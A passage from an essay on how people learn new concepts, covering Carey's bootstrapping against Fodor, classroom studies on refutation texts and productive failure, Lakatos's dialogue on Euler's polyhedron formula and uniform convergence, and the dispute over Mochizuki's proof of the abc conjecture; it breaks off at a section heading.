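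On this argument, people can learn which of their concepts apply to what, but they can't learn a concept richer than those they already have. Fodor allowed that people can combine concepts, such as "brown" and "cow" to form "brown cow". But he thought very few everyday concepts are combinations, since attempts to define words like "gold" or "dog" in simpler terms nearly always fail. He therefore held, at least for a time, that practically every concept we express with a single word is innate, even "carburettor", and that experience only triggers it. Most psychologists found this absurd, but that doesn't show which step of the argument is wrong.

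In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) argues that learners can acquire a concept without starting from the right guess. In her account, they start with placeholders, words or other symbols that at first have little meaning beyond their relations to each other. Learners then give the placeholders meaning by using them to model things they can already describe. Carey calls this "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

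She illustrates it with a school course on weight and density. Many children have one notion of heaviness that covers both, much as "degree of heat" covered both heat and temperature. They say confidently that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing.

At the start of the course, pupils can read the formula "density equals weight divided by volume" only as "something equals something else divided by something". They take "weight" to mean heaviness. "Density" means nothing to them, and most have no concept of volume either.

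The teacher then has the learners describe facts in their own terms, such as that bigger blocks of one material give bigger readings on the scale. They also work with drawings of equal-sized boxes with dots spread evenly among them. They count the dots and boxes, work out the number of dots per box, and find that any two of these numbers give the third.

Next they use the drawings to represent real objects, with boxes for volume and dots for weight. Two drawings with the same number of boxes can have different numbers of dots, so the pupils can see how blocks of the same size can differ in weight. The word "density" now has a meaning for them, because the number of dots per box represents it.

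The course also challenges the old notion. Pupils who say that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why fifty grains weigh something. They weigh a fingerprint and a signature on a very sensitive balance. By the end, they can state a rule for which objects float in a given liquid, a rule nobody could state using heaviness alone.

Carey's other main example is counting. American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four" soon after their second birthday, but at first the list means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They first learn what "one" means and take every other number word to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and then "four". They can get no further with the abilities they had as infants. Infants can keep track of three or four separate things at once, and they have a sense of larger quantities that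 is too rough to distinguish 10 from 11, so neither ability lets them represent exactly seven.

At around three and a half, children notice that each number word in the counting list means one more thing than the word before it, and they conclude that this also holds for the words after "four". They then know exactly what "seven" and "eight" mean without having been taught each meaning separately. Carey's best evidence that children make a single change, rather than learn many separate facts, is that a child's level is the same on very different tasks. Children who understand only "one" when asked to hand over a number of objects also understand only "one" in every other test.

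The philosopher Georges Rey defended Fodor by arguing that the last step of this account assumes what Carey has to explain. To conclude that the next word always means one more, a child must already be able to think "one more than that" about any number. A few examples also fit countless other patterns, so something in the child must favour the right one. Lance Rips and two colleagues had made a similar point in 2006. They argued that a child who knows a short list of number words has no evidence that the numbers don't start again after a while, as the hours on a clock do. In a reply to Rey, Carey (2014) maintains that bootstrapping meets Fodor's challenge and shows how learning can increase what a person can express.

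Other critics accept that people learn new concepts but doubt Carey's explanation. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, argue that people can also learn them without bootstrapping, and that bootstrapping isn't a single process. Jedediah Allen and Mark Bickhard, in a commentary on Carey, ask why her explanation needs innate concepts. Evolution must once have produced concepts from something that was not a concept, and they see no reason a child could not do the same.

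I think part of the dispute with Fodor turns on the phrase "already able to express".

Rey is right that a three-year-old already has the ingredients of "seven", because the child can add one thing to a small set and see that there is one more. But until the child learned the number words, no combination of the symbols they were actually using meant "seven". If Fodor is right, the concepts we are born with limit what any teacher could convey, and cognitive closure, a mind's permanent inability to acquire some concept, becomes a real possibility. Whether or not he is right, people do come to use "density" and "temperature" correctly, and researchers can measure what helps them learn to do so.

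### Does it help to meet the objections?

Conceptual change often takes years. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, reports that average students don't complete such changes until well into their second decade. Her later précis says that half of the Americans who take the SAT, a university entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals.

One easy way to help is a refutation text, which states a common mistake, says that it is a mistake and gives the correct account. A text on heat might say that many people think a metal spoon is colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, that this is a mistake, and that the metal only feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster.

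*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 71 articles with 10,265 participants. All the studies compared a refutation text with a text that covered the same content without the refutation. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on accurate beliefs (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.47), so the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of the comparison group. Inaccurate beliefs fell by a similar amount. The texts had no statistically significant effect on readers' attitudes or emotions, though only seven studies measured each.

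Danielson and colleagues estimate that the true effect of refutation texts in a new study could be anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, so some may do worse than ordinary texts. None of the 26 study features they examined, including the readers' level of education and the delay before the test, explained why the results varied so widely.

These trials are only indirect evidence about missing concepts, because many of them dealt with single claims, such as whether genetically modified food is safe, and readers already had the concepts needed to understand the correction. *Effect of Conceptual Change Oriented Instruction on Students' Understanding of Heat* (Baser, 2006) is closer to the Florentine case. Students whose lessons aimed at conceptual change learned more about heat and temperature than students who had traditional lessons. Students' general ability to reason logically also made a significant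 difference.

In "productive failure", a method developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, students try to solve a problem before anyone teaches them how. In a 2012 study, Kapur gave 133 ninth-graders in Singapore the scoring records of three football strikers and asked which was the most consistent. One group had to invent their own measures before the lesson. None of them knew the standard deviation, and their measures fell short of it. The teacher then compared these measures with the standard formula. The other group had the lesson first and practised afterwards. The two groups did equally well on routine calculations, but the students who had failed first did better on questions about the concept and on new kinds of problem.

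Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies of this kind in 2021, with more than 12,000 participants. Trying the problem first had an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations over being taught first (confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), and more in studies that followed Kapur's design closely. Among children in grades two to five, the results leaned towards teaching first. Kapur has an obvious interest in the method. In a 2017 review, Katharina Loibl, Ido Roll and Nikol Rummel also found limits to it, concluding that failing first helps mainly when the problem contains well-chosen contrasts or when the lesson builds on the students' own attempts.

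This is better evidence than the refutation texts provide, because these students lacked the concept. But the failures were the students' own, whereas Bricman and colleagues want a machine to lead learners back through its past debates. The closest thing to that in schools is teaching a science through its history.

The evidence for history-based teaching is much weaker. In a study published in 2000, Allan Irwin taught atoms and the periodic table to two groups of fourteen-year-olds of similar ability, using historical episodes with only one of them. He found no difference in how well they understood the modern science. A 2012 review of physics teaching by Elder Sales Teixeira, Ileana Greca and Olival Freire found some positive results but no agreement among the studies on whether history helps students learn the concepts. Studies this small could easily miss an effect as large as the one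 for productive failure.

Wiser (2012), by contrast, looks for the source of students' misconceptions in the history of heat. She then proposes computer models to correct them, without requiring students to repeat that history.

An outdated theory can still be a useful step in learning. Linn and Muilenburg (1996), in *Creating lifelong science learners*, compared two groups of eighth-graders. One group learned a simple model, close to Black's, in which heat flows from hot things to cold ones. The other learned the modern account, which explains heat by the motion of molecules. The first group learned more and was better at solving problems. Pupils could easily test the simple model in the classroom, but they had no way to check what molecules were doing.

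### The old concept stays

Learning a new concept doesn't remove the old one. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 undergraduates to judge as quickly as possible whether statements were true. Some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the earth", are true and fit a child's intuition. Others, such as "The earth revolves around the sun", are true but go against it. The students were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten subjects tested, including heat.

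Those statements might have been harder or less familiar. In a 2013 experiment, Deborah Kelemen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same statements to people with and without time pressure. Physical scientists were more likely to accept false explanations that appeal to a purpose, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe", when they were hurried than when they had time to think.

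So a learner can have Black's concept of temperature and still fall back on something like degree of heat. Wiser and Amin (2001), in *Is heat hot?*, tried to use this in their lessons by connecting the everyday view of heat with the scientific one. They report that this worked and note that young adolescents have trouble with the idea that both views are valid alternatives.

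## Euler's formula: explaining a concept by the objections that produced it

Retracing means explaining a result by taking the learner through the challenges and revisions that produced it. School experiments give little evidence on how well this works when the mistakes are other people's rather than the learner's own, but one detailed example shows what a complete explanation of this kind looks like. In *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, Lakatos (1963) invented a lesson in which pupils named after Greek letters argue with each other and their teacher about Euler's formula for solids. The dialogue ran to four journal articles, and many of the pupils' opinions come from real mathematicians, whom Lakatos identifies in the footnotes.

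A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces. Let V be the number of its corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a pyramid with a square base, V − E + F = 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that V − E + F seemed to equal 2 for every polyhedron.

René Descartes had come very close more than a century earlier. In a manuscript of about 1639 he stated that the faces of a solid have 2F + 2V − 4 angles in total, and that there are twice as many angles as edges. (A cube has 24 angles, and both rules give 24.) Combining the two statements gives Euler's formula in one line, but Descartes never did so. Lakatos thinks this was because Descartes was still thinking about faces and angles, whereas Euler saw that corners, edges and faces were the right things to count. Euler even had to find a new word for "edge".

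### Cutting up a rubber cube

The teacher offers a proof based on one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in the 1810s. The teacher supposes that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face and stretches the rest flat on a table. The flattened cube looks like a small square inside a large one, with four lines joining their corners. It has lost only a face, so V − E + F drops by one, to 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.

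The next step is to draw a diagonal across each of the five remaining faces, leaving only triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The triangles are then removed one by one. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, and neither changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the flat network also had a total of 1, and the whole cube, with one more face, has 2. Nothing in the argument seems to depend on the solid being a cube.

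A pupil called Gamma objects to the last step. If we take a triangle out of the middle of the network, we lose a face but no edges or corners. The proof therefore has a gap, but the formula still holds for the cube. Lakatos calls this a "local" counterexample because it refutes one step of the proof. A "global" counterexample refutes the formula itself. The teacher replies that we should remove only triangles on the boundary. Gamma then finds an order of removing boundary triangles that leaves the network in two pieces. An order that avoids this always exists, but according to Lakatos nobody offered a proof of that until 1941.

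### What to do with a monster

The first global counterexample is a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier described it soon after Cauchy's proof appeared. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, in which some transparent crystals contained other crystals.

Delta, the most conservative pupil, answers that the hollow cube isn't a polyhedron. Delta now defines a polyhedron as a surface, and the hollow cube is two surfaces. Alpha then joins two triangular pyramids along a single edge, which makes one connected surface with a total of 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds to the definition that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Alpha produces a picture frame with mitred joints, which has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the total is 0.

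Delta answers this too, by requiring that through any point in space there be some plane that cuts a polyhedron in a single polygon. No plane through a point in the middle of the frame cuts the frame that way. Ernest de Jonquières seriously proposed this rule around 1890. Alpha asks why Delta doesn't just define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. Lakatos calls Delta's strategy "monster-barring". It can protect the formula from any counterexample, but each new definition is designed only to exclude the latest one.

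Another pupil, Beta, would rather admit the exceptions and list them. Beta says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". But Beta can't know that the list is complete. Lhuilier believed that his own list was complete, but he had missed the joined pyramids, which Johann Hessel found twenty years later. Beta therefore restricts the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This is safe but needlessly narrow. A cube with a shallow pyramid-shaped dent in one face isn't convex, but it still gives 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. The proof also doesn't use convexity, so the restriction doesn't explain why the formula fails for the picture frame.

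The teacher accepts the frame as a genuine counterexample and finds that the proof fails at its first step, because a rubber picture frame cannot be stretched flat after a face is cut out. So the teacher makes that step a condition of the theorem. The theorem becomes that V − E + F = 2 for "simple" polyhedra, which are those that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Lakatos calls this "lemma-incorporation", a lemma being a smaller claim that a proof relies on.

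Alpha says, "To show that I understand, I shall refute you." A footnote credits the philosopher Karl Popper with three levels of understanding an argument: feeling that one has grasped it, being able to repeat it, and being able to refute it. Priestley reached the third level when he used charcoal and iron scale against Lavoisier. Alpha reaches it with a small cube standing on the middle of a bigger one. This solid is simple, but its vertices minus its edges plus its faces equal 16 − 24 + 11 = 3, instead of the 2 that Euler's formula gives.

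The failure is now in the second step. The top of the big cube is a square ring around the small one. A line from the ring's inner boundary to its outer boundary adds an edge without dividing the face in two, so there is no new face to cancel the new edge. The teacher adds a second condition, that any line drawn across a face must cut it into two pieces, and calls faces that meet this condition "simply connected". The theorem now covers simple polyhedra with simply connected faces.

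### A concept that came out of the proof

Nobody in the class had the concept of a simple polyhedron when the lesson began, and nobody would have had a reason to want it. The concept doesn't require flat faces or straight edges. A globe with a political map on it qualifies if we count the countries and seas as faces and none of them forms a ring, the way Italy does around San Marino. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes neat deductions from exact definitions as the end points of this kind of debate, perhaps only temporary ones. The concepts start out vague or ambiguous and become sharper as people argue about the proof.

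Late in the dialogue a pupil called Pi defends Delta. Every solid the early writers had in mind could be stretched flat, so for them the formula was true and the proof had no mistake. The critics had widened the word "polyhedron" to cover picture frames, then blamed the formula for failing there. On this view Delta stayed loyal to an old concept, and "All polyhedra have a total of 2" was true in the old language and false in the new one.

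Pi nevertheless prefers the new language, because people can do more with it. The class reaches a formula that also covers the awkward cases. For a solid with T tunnels and R ring-shaped faces, each with a single hole, V − E + F = 2 − 2T + R. The mitred frame has one tunnel and no rings, which gives 0. The small cube on the big one has no tunnel and one ring, which gives 3. For a frame without mitre joints, whose front and back are rings, V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, the same as for a cube. Someone who had only Euler's formula would count this frame as another success, but it gives 2 only because the effects of its tunnel and two rings cancel.

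Even the count of vertices, edges and faces depends on how people see the figure. Johannes Kepler's "urchin" is a spiky solid that can be seen as twelve interlocking five-pointed stars, which gives 12 vertices − 30 edges + 12 faces = −6, or as sixty small triangles, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809 that this solid breaks Euler's formula. In 1858 he announced that the formula holds for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones, and did not mention that he had changed his mind. Lakatos suspects that Poinsot had come to see only the triangles.

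### Sums that jump

Lakatos found the same pattern in the theory of infinite series. In 1821 Cauchy stated that if we add up infinitely many continuous functions, and the series converges, then the sum is continuous. The graph of a continuous function has no jumps. The series sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − … appears to refute Cauchy's statement. Each term is a smooth wave. Between −π and π the sum equals x/2, so it climbs towards 1.57 as x approaches π. At π itself every term is zero, so the sum drops to 0.

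Niels Henrik Abel called this an exception in 1826 and limited himself to power series, much as Beta had limited himself to convex solids. In 1847 Philipp Seidel instead went back to Cauchy's proof, which splits the sum into its first n terms, whose sum is continuous, and a remainder that is small if n is large. But an n large enough to make the remainder small at one point may not be large enough at another.

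The trouble is easier to see in a simpler series, whose running total after n terms is xⁿ, for x from 0 to 1. At x = 0.9 the total falls below 0.01 after 44 terms, and at x = 0.99 after 459. The number of terms needed grows without limit as x approaches 1. At x = 1 the total stays at 1, so the final sum is 0 for every x below 1 and jumps to 1 at x = 1.

Convergence is "uniform" if, for any margin of error, a single n is enough for every x. Ordinary convergence allows a different n for each x. The proof of Cauchy's theorem needs the remainder to be small at neighbouring points for the same n. Uniform convergence guarantees this, so the theorem is true for it. It's hard to see how anyone could arrive at this distinction just by thinking about the word "converge".

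Historians dispute this version of events. According to nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, Cauchy denied that such series were counterexamples, arguing that they did not converge everywhere. He used infinitely small quantities, and he may have required convergence at points infinitely close to π as well as at π. Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017) argue that his proof is closer to modern work with infinitesimals than to the now standard approach, which avoids them. Lakatos himself came to defend a similar reading. If it is right, Cauchy had not quite made the mistake that Seidel corrected.

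Karl Weierstrass, who did most to establish uniform convergence, seems to have reached it by a separate route. He developed it in his Berlin lectures on other kinds of function and apparently never referred to Cauchy's theorem or to Seidel. The concept therefore has at least two histories, and a teacher could follow either one or devise a route that nobody took.

### Definitions without a past

Lakatos complains that textbooks begin with the definitions that an argument produced and leave out the argument. In 1865, August Möbius introduced the rule that exactly two faces must meet at every edge, to exclude joined pyramids. Later textbooks printed his definition without mentioning the pyramids, so their readers can learn it but can't tell why it says "exactly two". The definition of an ordinary polyhedron in the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* took 45 lines.

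Wolfson's *Philosophy Enters the Mathematics Classroom* gives another of Lakatos's examples, from Walter Rudin's *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*. Rudin defines functions of "bounded variation", whose total rise and fall is finite, without saying why anyone should single them out. He gives the reason later, in a theorem about a kind of integral that he has introduced just as abruptly. Lakatos remarks that "two mysteries do not add up to understanding". Camille Jordan had arrived at these functions in 1881 by asking how far he could extend an earlier proof about Fourier series.

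Descartes made a similar complaint in 1641. Some critics of his *Meditations* had asked him to set out his arguments as a geometer would, with definitions and axioms first. In the Second Replies, printed with the book, he distinguished two methods of demonstration. Analysis shows how a result was discovered, and an attentive reader who follows it will understand the result as well as if he had discovered it himself. Synthesis starts from definitions, postulates and axioms and derives each conclusion from what came before. Descartes said he had used only analysis in the *Meditations* because it was the best method for teaching. He suspected that the ancient geometers also knew analysis but valued it so highly that they kept it secret.

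The opening of the *Meditations* reads like a series of challenges. The narrator trusts his senses, then remembers that they have deceived him. He thinks he can't be wrong about sitting by the fire, but he has dreamed of sitting there. He reasons that arithmetic would be true even in a dream, but some powerful being might be deceiving him about that too. A reader who has felt the force of each doubt understands why Descartes wants a belief that survives all of them. But the route is at least partly invented, since the book spreads the argument over six days and Descartes had been thinking about metaphysics since about 1629.

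He also admitted that analysis, unlike synthesis, can't force agreement from a stubborn or inattentive reader, who may miss one small point and then fail to see why the conclusion follows. With synthesis, a writer can show anyone who denies a conclusion which earlier statement it rests on. Someone who doesn't trust an oracle would therefore want the synthetic version for checking an answer, even if the analytic version were better for understanding it.

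### Explaining why the old view failed

Alasdair MacIntyre made a broader claim for this sort of history in a 1977 paper on what he called epistemological crises. One of his examples is a man who believes that his colleagues value him highly and is suddenly dismissed. The man needs an account that makes sense of his situation and explains how he came to be so wrong about it, which more facts alone won't give him. MacIntyre thought that scientific theories replace each other in the same way, and that Galileo's physics deserved acceptance partly because it made the difficulties of medieval science intelligible for the first time. He criticized Descartes for claiming to doubt everything while relying on the French and Latin he had inherited, along with the concepts that came with them.

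The philosopher Charles Taylor developed this argument and illustrated it with the example of motion. Aristotle's followers held that a thing moves only while something pushes it, so they had to explain what pushes an arrow once it has left the bow. Their answers, such as air rushing in behind the arrow, never worked well. In later physics, an arrow needs no push to keep going, and the question is what slows it down. Someone who holds the new view can explain why the old question was so troublesome, but nobody can use the old view to explain the new one's failings in the same way. This gives people a reason to adopt the new view, even if the two sides share no neutral rules for deciding between theories.

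The picture frame fits this account well. The concept of a simple polyhedron explains why Euler's formula looked true, since the solids people had tried could all be stretched flat, and why it fails for the frame. Delta's definitions can exclude the frame but can't explain either fact.

Chemistry fits MacIntyre's test less well, because Lavoisier's theory left unexplained why metals are alike, which the previous theory had explained. If a new framework had to explain everything its predecessor did, chemists should have waited another century before accepting Lavoisier's. The test is more reasonable if it covers only the places where the old view was failing by its own standards, as MacIntyre says in his later work. This narrower test also guards against explanations that anyone could make up. A conspiracy theorist can neatly explain why everyone else is fooled, but the people supposedly fooled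 don't recognise the problem that the explanation claims to solve.

### How much of this is history?

Lakatos admitted that his classroom discussion was more orderly than the real history. In one footnote he concedes that what Pi has just said about the early mathematicians is historically false, and adds that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". His pupils spend an afternoon or two on objections that mathematicians raised over most of a century. Jonquières was still treating the small cube on the big one as a monster almost eighty years after Lhuilier described it, and Poinsot seems never to have heard of it.

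The section on uniform convergence has drawn heavier criticism. Wolfson quotes the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness, who thought Lakatos did not know the history of Cauchy's theorem well enough. Another reviewer objected that Lakatos had isolated the problem from everything else analysts were then working on. Wolfson warns that teachers who use such dialogues should know they are artificial. That is a fair warning for teaching history. It matters less when retracing objections to explain mathematics, because an invented objection can expose a real gap in a proof.

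The logician Solomon Feferman argued in 1978 that proofs and refutations account for only part of the growth of mathematics, and many cases support him. Euclid's concept of a prime number has hardly changed in more than two thousand years, and no counterexample forced mathematicians to redefine anything in Fermat's last theorem between the 1630s and its proof in the 1990s. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue concedes that proofs tend to change the original claim in young theories but may not do so in mature ones. When people introduce a concept to unify several subjects or to shorten a calculation, there may be no series of refutations to retrace.

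Kuhn's observations about scientific training are a bigger problem for Lakatos because they concern learners. Physics students mostly read current textbooks rather than Newton or Einstein. These textbooks leave out most of the history or rearrange it so that earlier scientists seem to have been working towards the present theory. Kuhn compared scientists to characters in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, whose history is rewritten for them, but he thought the training worked. Students learn what "force" means by solving model problems, such as a falling stone and then a pendulum, until they can see a new problem as another of the same kind. They can learn a concept that took centuries to form without meeting any of the objections that produced it.

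### What the objections add

Retracing the objections gives learners a motive to understand the concept. The fact that some surfaces can be flattened after a face is cut out is mildly interesting at best on its own. It becomes interesting once learners have seen that Euler's formula, which looked certain, fails for a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame.

Surviving objections is weaker as evidence that a result is true. More than sixty years passed between Euler's formula and Lhuilier's hollow cube, and a person in 1800 who trusted the formula because it had survived every challenge would have been relying on nobody having thought of the right counterexample. A proof is much better evidence, but it assumes its definitions, so it can't show that "simple polyhedron" is a more useful concept than "convex polyhedron". Objections help to show this because they reveal what goes wrong with each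 alternative. MacIntyre's claim seems to me most convincing as an account of why people should adopt a concept, rather than of how they know that a theorem is true.

People probably don't need the objections to get the concept. Kuhn's physics students manage without them. A student could learn the definition of a simple polyhedron, look at a cube, a frame and a globe, and then correctly say whether a coffee mug fits it. In Lakatos's lesson too, students may learn mostly from the frame, an example that lies just outside the concept. A textbook could print the frame beside the definition and leave out the argument. To find out what the dialogue adds, a teacher would have to give it to one class and give another class a plain list of the same solids.

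The mathematician Otto Toeplitz, whose "genetic" calculus book Wolfson praises, allowed for a middle course in which a teacher studies the history and uses it to choose the problems and their order, without mentioning who first solved them or when.

The order does have one advantage over a list, which is that each of Alpha's objections uses only things the class already understands. The hollow cube requires only cubes and counting, and the ring-shaped face makes sense to anyone who has followed the drawing of diagonals. The pupils never have to accept an unexplained term, yet they finish with a concept they could not have defined at the start. Retracing could help with incommensurable concepts for the same reason, and Bricman and colleagues would need a machine's record of its own debates to make such retracing possible. Retracing would fail wherever an objection depended on a concept the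 learner lacked, unless somebody could retrace that concept first.

Somebody also has to choose what to leave out. Lakatos could reduce eighty years of false starts to a handful of solids because he knew how the argument would turn out. Hessel worked out his list of exceptions in 1832 without knowing that Lhuilier had published most of them twenty years earlier.

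## Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture: when an explanation does not get across

Lakatos's pupils can settle their disputes because each understands the solids the others bring up. Number theorists have argued for fourteen years about Mochizuki's proof, which most of them cannot follow, and they disagree about whether the fault lies with the proof or with its readers.

The proof is meant to establish the abc conjecture, which dates from 1985. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers that share no prime factor and satisfy a + b = c. Multiplying together the primes that divide a, b or c, using each prime only once, gives a number d. For 4 + 5 = 9 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, well above c. In most sums d is larger than c, but 1 + 8 = 9 involves only 2 and 3, so d is 6 and c is larger.

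There are infinitely many such exceptions. If a is 1 and c is any power of 9, then b is a multiple of 8. The three 2s in that 8 count only once in d, which keeps d below three-quarters of c. The conjecture, in the form given by O'Neil (2012) in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, is that only finitely many triples have c > d^(1+ε), for any fixed ε above zero, however small. The most extreme triple anyone has found is 2 + 3¹⁰ × 109 = 23⁵, where c is 6,436,343 and d is only 15,042, so c is about d^1.63.

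If c is always less than d², as it is in every known case, Fermat's last theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where x, y and z have no common factor. The primes that divide these powers are the primes that divide x, y and z, so d is at most xyz, which is less than z³. Since c is zⁿ, zⁿ is less than z⁶, and n is at most 5. Mathematicians had proved the theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by 1825.

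### Four papers from Kyoto

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, about 500 pages long in total, that he said proved the abc conjecture. They set out what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Mochizuki was already a leading figure in anabelian geometry, in which mathematicians reconstruct a curve or a number system from a group of its symmetries. Even so, few specialists got far with the papers. Project LANA (2026), a team that has worked on the theory since 2024, attributes this to the papers' length, their many new terms (such as "Hodge theater" and "log-shell") and their reliance on a vast body of his earlier work.

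That November O'Neil argued that nobody has a proof until they can readily convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them was Mochizuki's job. Number theorists who could not follow his argument could not tell whether it was valid, even if, as a logician might answer, its validity did not depend on who read it.

Mochizuki's circle made long efforts to explain the theory. Yamashita tried to make the survey *A Proof of the abc Conjecture after Mochizuki* as self-contained as possible, and the list *Guides on the IUT theory of Shinichi Mochizuki* includes workshop materials, lectures and videos. In a progress report in December 2014, Mochizuki advised readers to switch off habits of thought they had taken for granted for years. Workshops followed in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. In ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026), the number theorist Kiran Kedlaya recalls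 that many people with no background in IUT worked hard to digest it at Oxford in 2015. They presented Mochizuki's earlier papers to one another, which Kedlaya found enlightening, but it did not lead to a breakthrough.

### Two copies of arithmetic

Mathematicians can use a triple a + b = c to build an elliptic curve, which is given by a certain kind of cubic equation. Its "height" h is large when a, b and c contain high powers of primes, so the conjecture follows if h can't be too large compared with d. Mochizuki aims to show that Nh ≤ h + C, where N is at least 2 and C is comparatively small. Rearranging gives h ≤ C/(N − 1), which is the limit he needs.

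A few special curves have a companion curve whose height is both N times theirs and close to theirs, which seems absurd when the heights are large. Almost no curve has such a companion, so Mochizuki had to find a substitute.

Mochizuki takes two copies of a number system and matches each number in one with its Nth power in the other. If N is 2, then 3 goes with 9 and 5 goes with 25. Multiplication works the same way in both copies. For example, 3 × 5 is 15, which goes with 225, and 9 × 25 is also 225. Addition does not, because 3 + 5 is 8, which goes with 64, but 9 + 25 is 34. He asks what someone could work out about one copy while knowing only what it shares with the other.

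The answer can be more than one would expect. Project LANA gives a toy example that pairs the whole numbers with polynomials whose coefficients count modulo 3. Both systems have infinitely many primes, so we can match them up prime by prime and multiplication will agree. But 1 + 1 is a prime in the whole numbers, and in the polynomials it equals −1. Now take all the numbers we can get by adding and subtracting multiples of 4 and 6. This description uses addition, so it looks as if it should mean nothing on the other side. But these are simply the even numbers, the multiples of the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6, and we can find that divisor using multiplication alone. The description therefore carries over after all. (The team warns that the example lacks many important ingredients of the real theory.)

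### Corollary 3.12

The third paper contains the disputed step. Theorem 3.11 gives a recipe that uses only shared information to build a region containing every possible version of a certain quantity. The region is somewhat blurred because the shared information leaves three kinds of ambiguity. Corollary 3.12 states that the original quantity is no larger than the region. Mochizuki argues that the recipe is a second way of calculating the same quantity, so the original value must be among the possible ones. If he is right, the size of the region limits the height of the curve, and the abc conjecture follows.

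In March 2018 Peter Scholze of Bonn, who won a Fields Medal that summer, and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent several days in Kyoto discussing this with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They left convinced that the step fails. Each side of the matching has its own number line for measuring sizes, so comparing sizes requires saying how the lines correspond. In the same way, a room that measures 4 on a tape in metres measures about 13 on a tape in feet, though its size is the same.

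Scholze and Stix followed the correspondences around a loop and found them inconsistent. Mochizuki's actual matching uses the powers 1, 4, 9 and so on, up to the square of (ℓ − 1)/2, where ℓ is a prime chosen to suit the curve. One way around the loop leaves a size unchanged, and the other multiplies it by the average of those squares, which is ℓ(ℓ + 1)/12. For ℓ = 11 the factor is 11, and for ℓ = 101 it is more than 850. Allowing for this factor makes the inequality far too weak to prove anything about abc. Scholze and Stix concluded that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

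Mochizuki replied that his critics had simplified the theory so much that it no longer worked. He said they had treated copies as the same when the argument depends on keeping them distinct, and he agreed that the loop fails for anyone who works inside a single number system. *On the Essential Logical Structure of Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* (Mochizuki, 2021) calls such critics the "redundant copies school".

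The journal of Mochizuki's institute published the four papers in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in handling them. Publication changed few minds, and nLab still lists Corollary 3.12 as a conjecture. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper that shows an essential flaw in the theory.

Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona finds, in *Construction of Arithmetic Teichmuller Spaces III* (Joshi, 2024), that Mochizuki's proof of the corollary "appears incomplete", because it needs many really distinct versions of arithmetic and never establishes that they exist. Joshi thinks they do exist, and *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (Joshi, 2025) presents a theory meant to supply them, with IUT as a special case. In February 2025 Joshi circulated a preliminary proof of abc that follows Mochizuki's approach.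 Mochizuki had already dismissed this line of work as a misunderstanding of IUT, and Scholze did not accept it either.

### The wall

Project LANA is the most patient attempt so far to find out who is right. It aims to put the theory into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The core members include Kedlaya, Hoshi, and two mathematicians who had led a major Lean project. Hoshi's job was to explain IUT to the others. Kawakami helps fund the project.

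The team met for five intensive "bootcamps" between February 2025 and February 2026. These were more like Lakatos's classroom than a lecture course, because members kept returning to the same objection from different directions. The objection, which they call "the wall", comes between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12. At first they couldn't tell whether they had found a gap in the paper or hadn't understood it.

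After a year, the team could state the problem as a definite question. The same pair of number lines can be matched in two ways, one that comes directly from the original quantity and one that comes from the recipe. Does some choice within the permitted ambiguity make the two matchings equal? If so, the corollary and the abc conjecture follow. The team has no proof that such a choice exists, but doesn't think the claim is obviously false.

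Their July 2026 report partly supports each side. The loop that Scholze and Stix drew fails, and repairing it would ruin the inequality. But in the team's reading, Mochizuki compares two things on the same side of the matching, so the loop alone doesn't rule out his strategy. Kedlaya likewise thinks the apparent contradiction came from a miscommunication. Many members believe the original paper contains no proof that could be formalized in Lean, but the team did not all agree.

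One of their remarks shows how a single word can obscure the problem. Mochizuki writes that the output of the recipe is "linked" to the original input. In his usual sense, two such objects are linked if there is some exact match between their structures. But any two objects of this type have such a match, so calling them linked in that sense adds no information. Mochizuki may have a stronger meaning in mind, as mathematicians did when they distinguished uniform from ordinary convergence, but he would have to define it before anyone could use it in Lean.

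### What the author thinks his readers lack

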